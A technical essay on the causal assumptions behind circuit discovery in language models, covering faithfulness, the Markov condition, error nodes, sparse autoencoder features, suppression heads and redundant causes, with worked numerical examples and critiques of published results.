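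Weinberger thinks that homeostatic violations are common but mostly harmless, as long as a model describes the system at the right timescale. Over several hours, opening a window may make no difference to the temperature of a room with a thermostat. This is less reassuring for people who ablate parts of a network, because an ablation can remove the part that was compensating, just as opening the window would change the temperature again if someone disconnected the heating.

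Training also selects weights. If an early component makes a wrong token more likely, gradient descent can reduce the error by weakening that component or by strengthening a later one that opposes it. This makes opposing paths plausible, but the comparison with homeostasis is only an analogy. A thermostat measures the temperature and responds while it runs, whereas information in a transformer's forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. There is also no general reason to expect training to make two effects cancel exactly. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit oppose the name movers, but the model still usually gives the right name.

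*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence that trained weights are not a smooth random draw. It studies stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, and identifies sets of weights that training can't leave once it has reached them. In one set, all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero. In another, two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, so they receive identical updates and remain identical.

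These sets have no volume, so weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution would never land on them. But the noise in the training updates shrinks as the weights approach such a set, which can keep the weights nearby even when leaving would reduce the training error. Higher learning rates and smaller batches strengthen this effect. Chen and colleagues found evidence of it in trained deep networks, although their theory leaves out transformers for simplicity.

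Chen and colleagues' results undermine the assumption of smoothness, but they do not show that training favours cancellation. A neuron with zero weights has no influence for a graph to miss, and identical neurons reinforce each other. The weights also need not become exactly zero or the neurons exactly identical. In the simplest model they discuss, a weight approaches zero without reaching it, so exact violations can remain improbable while near violations become common.

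*When Dependence Disappears* describes another way for dependence to vanish, without a coincidence between coefficients or selection. In its toy example, the effect of predators on prey growth changes sign between two phases of an ecological cycle. If the system spends equal time in each phase, predators and prey growth can look nearly independent overall, though according to the article, this usually weakens the dependence without eliminating it. Features in a language model could behave similarly, but comparing individual inputs would reveal the effect, as in the coin example.

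### Variables without noise of their own

The linear version of the theorem assumes that every variable has its own noise. The discrete version treats a variable that is fully determined by its parents as another coincidence with probability zero. But such variables are normal in a neural network, because the input determines every activation.

Determinism can violate faithfulness even when no effects cancel. Suppose features C1 and C2 are exact copies of the same signal, and a later feature is Y = C1 + C2 + N, where N is independent noise. C1 is constant among inputs with the same value of C2, so it is independent of Y given C2. By the same reasoning, C2 is independent of Y given C1. A researcher who assumes faithfulness would delete both arrows and conclude that neither feature influences Y.

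The same thing can happen in a chain. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) considers X→Y→Z, where X fully determines Y, so Y is independent of Z given X. The PC algorithm, a standard method that deletes an edge whenever it finds such an independence, would remove the true edge between Y and Z. It would also remove any edge between X and Z, leaving Z unconnected.

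Inexact copies can cause a similar problem. Suppose C1 and N each have a standard deviation of 1, and C2 equals C1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between C1 and Y is then 0.89, but it falls to 0.10 given C2, even though C1 has a direct coefficient of 1. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), near-deterministic relationships like this are to be expected between variables that are almost indistinguishable, such as measurements at neighbouring points on a climate grid. Features in successive layers of a transformer may be related in the same way, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

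Boeken and colleagues' theorem does not remove this difficulty, because it guarantees only that some tiny change, such as adding a little noise, would make a deterministic model faithful, and nobody adds that noise to the network. Researchers have instead developed methods that account for determinism. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes an adaptation of the PC algorithm that tests whether two variables carry the same information about a third.

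Interventions are less vulnerable than tests on recorded activations, because changing C1 while leaving C2 alone changes Y by the full direct coefficient. A single intervention fails only if the network combines the copies differently, for example if either copy alone can produce the full effect.

### What access to the weights changes

A defender of faithfulness can reply that exact zeros are still rare, and that interpretability researchers can check for small effects in ways that observational scientists can't. Strong faithfulness addresses sampling error, which largely disappears when a researcher can run the same input with and without an intervention. An effect of 0.001 is then as easy to detect as an effect of 1, provided it exceeds the computer's rounding error. A researcher who suspects that two paths cancel can also hold the intermediate variables fixed, or calculate a direct connection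 from the weights.

This argument gives good reason to think that researchers could detect most of the influences that a graph misses, but weaker reason to trust the missing arrows in published graphs. Researchers use thresholds mainly to make graphs readable. If they kept every detectable effect, the graph of GPT-2 small could approach its full 32,000 edges.

How much the reply helps also depends on the procedure. Edges in attribution graphs represent direct effects, so an opposing path through other features can't cancel them, although pruning can still remove them. Kendiukhov's single-feature ablations measure only total effects, in which opposing paths can cancel.

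## Whether the Markov condition holds for extracted concepts

Faithfulness lets a researcher infer a missing arrow from an independence, but readers of a finished graph usually reason in the other direction. If the graph shows A acting on C only through B, they expect A to make no difference to C once B is fixed. That expectation depends on the Markov condition, which holds for a network's full computation graph but not, in general, for the features a researcher picks out of it.

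### Why the computation graph satisfies the condition

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) represents a small network as a structural causal model. The input X determines the first layer's activations, H1 = f1(X). These determine the second layer's activations, H2 = f2(H1), which determine the output, Y = f3(H2). Only X comes from outside the network, and the network adds no randomness.

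Every variable except X is therefore a fixed function of its parents, so once the parents' values are known, no other variable can add information about it. This satisfies the Markov condition. The argument works for a network of any size and for any collection of inputs.

The Markov condition requires treating the whole input as one variable. Words in a text are correlated, since a prompt that contains "Barack" will often contain "Obama". Features that respond to the two names will also be correlated, even if neither feature influences the other. A graph that makes each token a separate outside cause implies that the tokens are independent, which is false. Attribution graphs have a separate node for each token's embedding. This is fine when the graph describes one prompt, but it violates the condition when someone applies the same graph to many prompts.

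Selecting features creates a bigger problem, because omitting a common cause can break the condition and an extracted graph omits almost everything.

### Causes that the graph leaves out

Suppose an unselected feature U influences two later features, A = U + N1 and B = U + N2, where U, N1 and N2 are independent and have variance 1. A and B don't influence each other, but their correlation is 0.5. A graph containing only A and B should therefore have no arrow between them, but under the Markov condition, the missing arrow implies that they are independent.

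The damage from this depends on the procedure. Someone who ablates A will see that B doesn't respond and will correctly leave out the arrow, but someone who fits a graph to recorded activations will probably add a false one. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic case. A layer's activations may accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request without influencing the refusal, because a concept in an earlier layer drives both.

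A graph can omit a large share of the input to its important nodes. Ameisen and colleagues score how much of that input comes from features in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. Their default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

What the graph leaves out also depends partly on chance in training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares six autoencoders trained from different random starting points. Using the features selected in one run to decide which of another run's features to keep made the reconstructed graph worse, whichever run supplied the selection.

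Keeping every feature would still not guarantee the Markov condition, because the dictionary doesn't capture the whole signal. The largest dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their 18-layer test model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The missing part is still in the real network's residual stream, where it can be a common cause of many later features.

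*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that this error is systematic: part of it is predictable, and dictionaries of different sizes have large errors in the same contexts. Unlike random noise, the error may therefore be related to the features in earlier layers. The survey also cites a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing them from attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

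### When a feature is not the concept

A graph can also omit part of a concept that it appears to contain. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. The dictionary had split "say 'during'" into several narrower features, each active on only some of the prompts. If a graph includes one of these features, the concept can still act through the others even when that feature is held fixed.

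Dictionaries can even split a signal that runs along a single direction. Two features can point to opposite sides of that direction, so that their sideways parts cancel and their sum reconstructs the signal exactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct such a signal perfectly, and that the features in one can be almost perpendicular to those in another. The same signal would then have different parents in graphs built from different dictionaries.

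The two features in such a pair rise and fall together, so recorded activations wouldn't reveal that a graph had left one out. But ablating one feature removes half the signal and leaves the other feature's perpendicular part uncancelled. If each feature points 80 degrees away from the signal, this leftover part is 2.8 times as large as the original signal, in a direction where the network originally had no signal.

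The rule that keeps features sparse can also add misleading arrows to a causal graph. A TopK autoencoder scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 1 and two features score 3 and 2, so the first is active and the second is zero. If something upstream lowers the first score to 1, the second feature jumps from 0 to 2, although its own score hasn't changed. A researcher tracing effects would draw an arrow to the second feature, even though it changed only because of the autoencoder's selection rule.

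Some features never activate for the concept they seem to represent. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained autoencoders on a toy network whose true features were known. In a poor autoencoder, 18 features closely matched the direction of a true feature, but 3 of them stayed at zero when that true feature was present. In a good autoencoder, this happened with 2 of 22 matches, because the network had stored two concepts as opposite directions along one line and the autoencoder's single feature for that line responded to only one of them. Among 83 concepts in GPT-2 small, Bal found seven close matches, one of which never fired. Seven matches are far too few to estimate a rate for real models. But when a node stays at zero while its concept is present, the concept is missing from the graph, just as it would be if nobody had selected it.

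Averaging activations over tokens can make a causal chain violate the Markov condition even when the features themselves are good. Suppose feature B has activation 2 on one of two tokens and 0 on the other, or 1 on both. Its average is 1 either way. A later feature C fires only where B exceeds 1.5, so it fires only in the first case. If an earlier feature A determines which case occurs, then A changes C without changing B's average. A graph of averages would show A acting on C directly, although the whole effect runs through B.

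Measuring activations at only some token positions can cause a similar problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared what a feature's activations predict with what editing the feature does, using autoencoders for GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model. In some cases an omitted-variable term accounted for most of the difference between the two, and the difference arose at token positions that the measurement didn't include.

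### Holding the parents fixed

Researchers can test for omitted causes directly, because they can overwrite any activation they like. The experiments that Mazaheri and colleagues use to find direct arrows can also check a finished graph:

1. Choose a node C and list the parents that the graph gives it.
2. Run the network on a prompt and store the values of C and those parents.
3. Change something that is neither a parent of C nor downstream of it, such as an earlier feature or a word in the prompt.
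4. Run the network again with this change, overwriting each listed parent with its stored value.
5. Check whether C has moved.

If the list of parents is complete, the value of C does not change, because the network has no noise. A change larger than rounding error means that C has a cause missing from the list.

When C's recorded parents are held fixed, changing an earlier feature A moves C only if A affects C by a route missing from the graph. Changing A won't expose an omitted common cause U, because U doesn't depend on A. Swapping in a different prompt can expose U, because U depends on the input. If C moves after the swap, this violates the Markov condition only if the graph includes the input as a node, or if U is also related to another node that isn't downstream of C. The second condition is very likely to hold in a network where everything derives from the same text.

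Overwriting the parents is better than comparing prompts on which they happen to have the same values. Suppose that A acts on C only through B, and that an omitted feature U acts on both B and C:

- B = A + U + N1
- C = B + U + N2

A, U, N1 and N2 are independent with variance 1. Among prompts with the same value of B, a high A tends to go with a low U, since B is roughly their sum. A and C therefore have a correlation of −0.32 given B, which looks like a direct inhibitory arrow from A to C. When the researcher overwrites B, raising A doesn't change C, but swapping the prompt does, because U has changed. Together the two interventions show that there is no direct arrow from A to C and that the graph is missing something else that affects C.

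When the parents are autoencoder features, the researcher also has to decide what to do with the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a common method, which is to change the chosen features, decode the result and add back the original error. Ablating nine features this way cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average, which is good evidence that the nine features matter. In a parent-fixing test, however, keeping the original error would hold an omitted cause fixed along with the parents, making the test too easy to pass. It would be better to run the test twice, once with the original error and once with the error that the changed prompt produces, and compare how far C moves.

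Interpreting a failed test requires no assumption of faithfulness, but interpreting a passed one does, since the effects of two omitted causes on C might cancel out. The result also depends on which changes the researcher tries. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore searches for the most damaging settings of the parts that a graph leaves out. Graphs pruned without this search often did much better on the task than the real model, reaching nearly 100% accuracy, so they were clearly missing something about the network they were supposed to describe. The paper argues that much of the earlier work on finding subnetworks probably has the same problem.

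### What error nodes restore

Comparing a graph's output with and without its error nodes gives a rough idea of how much the features miss. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, did this for Llama-2-7B-chat after replacing its MLP layers with transcoders of 4,096 features each. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the replacement's, which is zero when the two are identical. On ten samples, the mean was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them.

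The second number means that, without error nodes, the graphs predicted the model's output much worse than a uniform guess would. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.4, if Wagle and colleagues measured it in the usual direction and with natural logarithms.

This doesn't mean that transcoders in general are so poor. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement model often predicted the right token without any correction. Some of Wagle and colleagues' transcoders were weak, explaining only 21% of the variance at layer 3 and 44% at layer 5, although the paper's text reports more than 98% for every layer. Their error nodes also stand in for the embeddings, attention outputs and residual stream, which the transcoders don't represent. With ten samples and a standard deviation of 18.32, the exact figure is unreliable,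 but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The result shows that error nodes make the sums correct, which is true by definition. An error node's value is the layer's true output minus the transcoder's reconstruction, so adding it back gives the true output however bad the reconstruction is. Even a transcoder that always produced zero would pass, because the error node would equal the layer's entire output. The result therefore doesn't support Wagle and colleagues' conclusion that error nodes make the graph a faithful account of the computation.

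Suppose a layer's true output is 5a, where a is the activation of an earlier feature, and the transcoder reconstructs it as 3a. On a prompt where a = 1, the output is 5, the reconstruction is 3 and the error node is 2, so the graph's total is correct. If we then ablate the feature, the real layer's output falls to 0, but the graph predicts 2, because the error node keeps its value from before the ablation. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, a replacement model with error terms behaves identically to the original only on the input used to calculate those terms.

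The error depends on earlier features, so it should have incoming arrows, but Ameisen and colleagues' error nodes have none. Adding these nodes makes an omitted cause visible in the graph but still leaves out what caused it. This matters most on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues could not find out what triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

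Error nodes are still useful for measuring how much of the computation a graph leaves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score reflects the share of influence on the output that travels from the input entirely through features. On one prompt, it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, and 0.37 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026), a circuit-tracing method for diffusion models, separates signal that the transcoder failed to capture from features that the researcher left out to save space. Comparing the two shows whether the researcher mainly needs a better transcoder or a larger graph.

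A graph of all the ordinary MLP neurons needs no error nodes, because the neurons reproduce the layer exactly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives such a graph a replacement score of 1.0. But the graph is large, and keeping only the strongest neurons to shrink it leaves out causes. With only 10 to 100 active units, one published family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons did, though TopK transcoders did not.

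### Causal Concept Graphs

Most of these problems occur in a method that learns its arrows from recorded activations. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) wanted to show how concepts interact while GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, works on reasoning questions. For each of three question sets, they took 300 examples and averaged the layer-12 activations over each prompt's tokens. They then trained a TopK autoencoder on each set, with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active on each example. They kept the 64 most frequently active features and fitted a linear model that predicts each feature from the others, with penalties that favour few arrows and no cycles. Each of the three graphs has between 226 and 260 arrows.

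The true causal graph of these 64 features has no arrows. The autoencoder computes all 64 at once from GPT-2's layer-12 activations. Within a forward pass, layer 12 can influence only later layers, so no layer-12 feature can affect another, even at a different token. Ablating one feature and rerunning the autoencoder on the altered activations might change other features, but only because of how the autoencoder divides the activations into features.

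The fitted arrows must therefore reflect correlations that arise in other ways. Earlier layers activate many of the features together, and certain words tend to occur together in the questions. The TopK rule adds more correlations, since one feature can become active only if another becomes inactive. An arrow from one concept to another may still usefully show that the two tend to occur together in these questions, but it isn't evidence that GPT-2 uses one to produce the other.

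Meherab and colleagues tried to test causation using their Causal Fidelity Score. They set one feature to zero and measured the average change in the features it points to. The score compares this effect for features with many outgoing arrows and for random features, with 1 meaning no difference. Their graphs scored 5.654 on average, compared with 1.032 for choosing features at random and 2.479 for choosing the most active features.

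The intervention is done in the fitted model, without running GPT-2. To predict the value of feature j, that model multiplies each feature's activation cᵢ by its fitted weight Wᵢⱼ and adds up the results. Setting cᵢ to zero therefore changes the prediction by cᵢWᵢⱼ. The "effect" of a feature is just its activation multiplied by the weights of its arrows, and it would be equally large if every arrow were spurious.

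The comparison is also close to circular. The procedure picks features because they have many outgoing arrows, then measures their effects along those arrows. Random features often have no outgoing arrows, so their measured effect is zero and the ratio hits the limit of 10 that Meherab and colleagues set. They acknowledge this and suggest comparing only with random features that have at least one arrow. They seem too generous, though, in calling the reported score a lower bound on the grounds that the limit holds it down. The ratios reach the limit only because the comparison features have no arrows, and the fairer comparison could easily give a lower score.

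Meherab and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Their model is linear, while transformers are not, and they studied only one layer of one network. They compared their method with simplified versions of other methods, and used the same examples for training and evaluation. They advise readers to treat the graphs as "partial evidence, not a complete explanation". To get evidence about GPT-2 itself, they would have to take features from different layers, ablate the earlier ones in the running network and measure whether the later ones change.

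## Opposing paths that cancel

Ablating a feature in the running network measures its real effect on later features, but only as a total over all the paths between them. A transformer has many such paths, and some have opposing effects. Components can only add to the residual stream, so a component can remove an earlier signal only by adding its negative.

With the final normalisation factor held at its actual value, a token's logit is also a sum of signed contributions from the model's components. Each contribution is the component's activation multiplied by how much one unit of that activation raises or lowers the logit.

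Suppose feature A records that the word "Adobe" appeared earlier in a text. A copying head reads A and adds 3 to the logit of "Adobe". A suppressing head also reads A and subtracts 2.8. The rest of the network contributes 5, so the logit is 5.2.

| Removed | Logit of "Adobe" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 | |
| Feature A | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| Copying head | 2.2 | −3.0 |
| Suppressing head | 8.0 | +2.8 |

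The algebra is the same as in the three-variable model, except that the paths do not quite cancel. With a threshold of 0.5, a researcher would find both heads and miss the feature that drives them. A researcher who kept only the components that raise the logit would see a copying head with no apparent cause.

### Heads and neurons that suppress tokens

The best-documented suppressors are heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small, the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues passed the network's representation of a name through each head's output-value weights, with the sign flipped, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head, so these heads in effect copy names with a negative sign, which lowers the names' logits.

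Head 10.7 does the same thing to many words besides names. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on ordinary web text and described a process with three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

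The weights support this description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. For 95.7% of it, the head attends to a token more than to any other when the residual stream predicts that token. McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except suppress attended tokens that the network was already predicting strongly. The head kept 76.9% of its original effect on the output distribution. The researchers do not explain exactly when the head switches on, or how strongly.

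An earlier "love" therefore raises the logit of "love" through the copying components and lowers it through head 10.7. Head 10.7 responds to the copying components' output, so removing them also removes the suppression. The cancellation is only partial. On the IOI task, the negative heads don't suppress the right name enough to change the model's top prediction.

Single neurons can suppress tokens too. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) estimated each neuron's direct effect on every token's logit by multiplying the neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces the logits. Some neurons lower the logits of related tokens, such as those containing an opening parenthesis. In five versions of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the logits of related tokens became more common from about the middle of the network until the last layers, where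 suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern.

These suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to fire just before a year. Anyone who inferred its effect from recorded activations would probably conclude that it raises those logits.

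Other neurons suppress the token the network has just read. According to *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), more than 80% of the neurons that detect a specific token write in a direction that points away from it and also promote candidates for the next token.

### Why influence does not carry along a chain

Opposing paths also make it risky to read an extracted graph as a chain of causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder didn't cause the survival, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. The boulder threatens the hiker along one path and prompts the ducking along another.

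Philosophers put this by saying that counterfactual dependence is not transitive: C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, works out when the chain does hold. Suppose that in some particular situation A, B and C have the values a₁, b₁ and c₁, that B depends on A, and that C depends on B. Then C depends on A if there are other values a₂, b₂ and c₂ such that:

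- changing A to a₂ changes B to b₂;
- setting A to a₂ and B to b₂ together gives C the value c₂, which differs from c₁.

Halpern proves that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. The boulder example fails the second condition, because a hiker who faces no boulder and doesn't duck survives.

Checking these conditions means working out what happens to C when A changes, so Halpern also gives two conditions that are easier to check. C is guaranteed to depend on A if each possible value of B results from some value of A, and if every path from A to C runs through B. The second condition rules out a path around B that could cancel the effect through B.

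The requirement about the values of B rules out a failure that involves no opposing paths. In an example Halpern takes from the philosopher Michael McDermott, a dog bites a man's right hand, so he detonates a bomb with his left hand instead. The bite changes how he presses the button, and pressing the button sets off the bomb, but the bomb would have gone off without the bite. Something similar can happen in a transformer because an attention head outputs a vector. An earlier feature might change one part of that vector while a later feature reads another part. Both edges in the chain would be strong, but the earlier feature would not affect the later one through it.

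Mueller argues that neural networks will rarely meet either set of conditions. Many neurons feed B, so A alone is unlikely to control its value. B will also hardly ever lie on every path from A to C. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so there are over nine million paths through one neuron in each of two successive layers. The residual stream as a whole would be a bottleneck, but it is too coarse a unit to explain much.

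The argument about the number of paths is more convincing. Halpern's conditions concern a single situation, and on a single prompt the other inputs to B are already fixed, so any change to A determines what B becomes. The requirement that C end up different can fail, but in a network with continuous activations C will seldom end up exactly the same. Mueller acknowledges that influence in networks comes in degrees but points out that researchers make it yes-or-no again when they apply a threshold. A can affect B strongly, and B can affect C strongly, while the effect of A on C stays below the threshold.

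Mueller's case study shows how such a threshold can hide upstream features. Marks and colleagues had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with the next number. Their graph included a succession feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges led into it. The method scored every feature by its effect on the difference between two output logits, so it could leave out features that mattered only for building the succession feature.

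Mueller reran the same method but changed the target from the logit difference to the activation of the succession feature. The new graph contained features and edges that the original lacked. One chain ran from detectors for specific numbers in layer 0, through detectors for number sequences in layer 1, to detectors for *increasing* sequences in layer 2. Another led from features that respond to any comma to features that respond to commas inside lists of numbers. The new graph also showed that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers, although Marks and colleagues had described a more general mechanism.

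This is good evidence that whether an edge is missing can depend on which output the researcher measures. It doesn't establish that opposing paths had hidden the earlier features. The features' effects may instead have faded before reaching the logits, and Mueller did not distinguish between these explanations.

With this remedy, Mueller's graph also picked up features that respond to numbers inside citations, which probably have more to do with the sample of text than with counting. Keeping every local influence would make most graphs unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping some and testing on more varied text. Mueller also advises reading each edge as a claim about the two nodes it joins, and assuming nothing about nodes further apart unless the node between them is a bottleneck.

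### What each kind of graph loses

In the "Adobe" example, a method that measures total effects, such as Kendiukhov's single-feature ablation, would show no edge from A to a late feature that tracked the logit. ACDC would do better because it tests the edges from A to the two heads separately, and each edge matters a lot.

Whether circuit discovery keeps a suppressor depends on how it scores the output. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods may ignore negative components if they search only for components that help with the task. ACDC avoids this when it measures distance from the full model's output, because removing a suppressor changes the output, as removing a promoter does. A fidelity score may not reveal the omission, since the simpler IOI circuit scored well without any negative heads.

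Attribution graphs record direct effects, so a graph with attention heads as nodes would show A's positive edges to the copying head and the suppressing head, followed by those heads' edges of +3 and −2.8 to the logit. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs do not include attention heads as nodes. If the pruning rule ranks contributions by absolute size, two strong opposing edges will both survive pruning.

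Pruning removes more of the opposition when it is spread across many components. Suppose the −2.8 comes from 280 neurons that each subtract 0.01, and the researcher keeps the largest contributions until they make up 80% of the total, ignoring signs. The total is 5.8, so the graph has to account for 4.64. The copying head supplies 3 of that and 164 neurons supply the rest. The pruned graph then shows a net push of about 1.4 towards "Adobe", when the true figure is 0.2. Each remaining arrow is correct, but together they greatly overstate how much A matters.

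Graphs made only of active features also miss inhibition strong enough to silence a feature. Suppose a feature receives +2 from one source and −3 from another. Its total input is −1, and an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero, keeps it inactive. The *circuit-tracer* tool computes effects only between features that are not zero, so the suppressed feature and both edges into it are missing from its graphs. If the −3 were weakened to −1, the feature would become active and the inhibitory edge would appear.

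Ablation would reveal this, because removing the source of the −3 raises the feature's activation to 2. A total-effect experiment that records every later feature can therefore reveal an influence that a direct-effect graph omits. The direct-effect graph can still show separate paths whose effects the experiment adds together.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found the same asymmetry in vision models, where standard interpretability tools were poorly suited to studying inhibition. They propose looking at "maximally tense" images, which excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, and separating the parts of each image that excite the feature from those that inhibit it. The same idea could help with language models, since the graphs for prompts on which a feature is barely active despite being inhibited would show both excitatory and inhibitory edges.

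### How much opposition there is

Opposition in transformers extends well beyond a few suppressing heads. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) divides the logit of the predicted token into contributions from individual MLP neurons and attention channels (a channel is one of the numbers in a head's output). Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution towards it. In the paper's main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, they added up to 20 times the net contribution.

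How researchers handle the signs therefore affects their estimate of a circuit's size. In the main model, 53 components account for 90% of the net push, but reaching 90% of the total with signs ignored takes 23,971. Oskin prefers the smaller number and shows that removing a few of the top contributors usually changes the prediction, while removing random components rarely does. Still, if the opposing push is 20 times the net, the supporting push must be about 21 times the net, and those 53 components provide only around 4% of it. The other 96% also pushes towards the predicted token, but the opposing push cancels most of it.

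Oskin found even heavier cancellation inside the network. About a dozen upstream components account for 90% of the input to a typical neuron when their contributions are added with their signs, but it takes many thousands to reach 90% when the signs are ignored.

These totals show that an early feature read by many components will usually affect the output through both positive and negative terms, so its total effect may be much smaller than its effects along separate paths. They do not measure path cancellation directly, because the positive and negative contributions to a logit may come from different sources, and ablating one source would then still reveal its effect.

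### Whether the opposition has a purpose

A large negative contribution can look like evidence that the network has a circuit for rejecting a particular token. Oskin tested this with pairs of positions in real text where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different continuations, X and Y. If such circuits exist, contributions against X should be unusually strong at the position where the model predicts Y.

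Oskin compared X with a competitor drawn from the model's top 50 candidates and with a random token from the vocabulary. The table's first three columns of numbers give the opposing push divided by the supporting push. The last two show how much a token's logit rose after Oskin removed the eight components that opposed it most.

| Model | X (losing token) | Competitor | Random token | Rise for X | Rise for competitor |
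|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Relative to its support, the losing token faced no more opposition than the others. The opposition was also not concentrated in a few components. The share of the model needed to reach 90% of it stayed the same, to within a percentage point, after Oskin randomly shuffled the signs of the contributions. In almost every pair, the net push on X was still positive where it lost, and Y won because its push was larger.

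Part of the opposition does not depend on the text, because it comes from each component's average output, which is the same at every position. This part made up about three quarters of the opposition in Oskin's main model, half in GPT-2, and a quarter in the Gemma and Qwen models. Removing it did not change the result.

Oskin concludes that the models have no circuits for "not this token", and that the opposing mass is a by-product of carrying information through a shared residual stream. The test supports this for opposition as a whole. Thousands of components push down any given token, so some will have sizeable negative edges by chance. A negative edge alone is therefore not enough evidence of a suppression mechanism.

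This objection does not apply to copy suppression, because the evidence for it does not depend on the size of the negative contributions. McDougall and colleagues showed that head 10.7 detects the token the network is about to copy and lowers that token's score specifically, and that it does this for nearly every token in the vocabulary. Oskin's test could easily miss such a head because it examines channels one at a time, and head 10.7 spreads its output over 64 channels, each of which might look unremarkable. The test could also miss the head because the losing tokens in Oskin's pairs are not necessarily words the model was about to copy from earlier in the text.

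Suppression neurons are consistent with Oskin's results, because a test for components that switch on only when a token loses would not find them. These neurons fire most often when the token they suppress does come next, so they push it down when it wins as well as when it loses. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they help calibrate the prediction, which would mean that they suppress likely tokens in general.

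Even for head 10.7, a specific effect does not establish why the head formed. Removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the theory that such heads form to curb overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues caution that this effect on confidence may be incidental. The head might have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers, or to stop the model from repeating the current token. Such repetition is a particular risk in GPT-2 because it uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to predict them. That cannot be a complete explanation, since McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

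## Redundant causes that hide one another

When two components are redundant, removing one changes little because the other is enough by itself, and only removing both has a large effect. The "Adobe" example shows the opposite pattern, since removing either head moves the logit by about 3 but removing both moves it by only 0.2.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller explains two kinds of redundancy with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have broken the bottle, its breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle if she had missed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that testing whether the effect would have happened without one particular cause fails in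 both cases.

In preemption, something keeps the spare quiet. Suppose a prompt switches on a primary component P and a spare S, but S produces an output R only when P is off:

- R = S AND NOT P
- Y = P OR R

Removing P leaves Y on but switches R, the spare, from off to on. A researcher who records only Y will miss this change, which is visible when every later component is recorded. In overdetermination, removing one cause produces no such change, because the second cause was already doing the same thing.

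The spare component S is roughly like the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. Mueller writes that ablation would find the primary component and miss the spare, but this is true only if the spare makes up for just part of the loss when the primary is ablated. If it makes up for all of the loss, ablating either component alone doesn't change the output, so ablation misses both.

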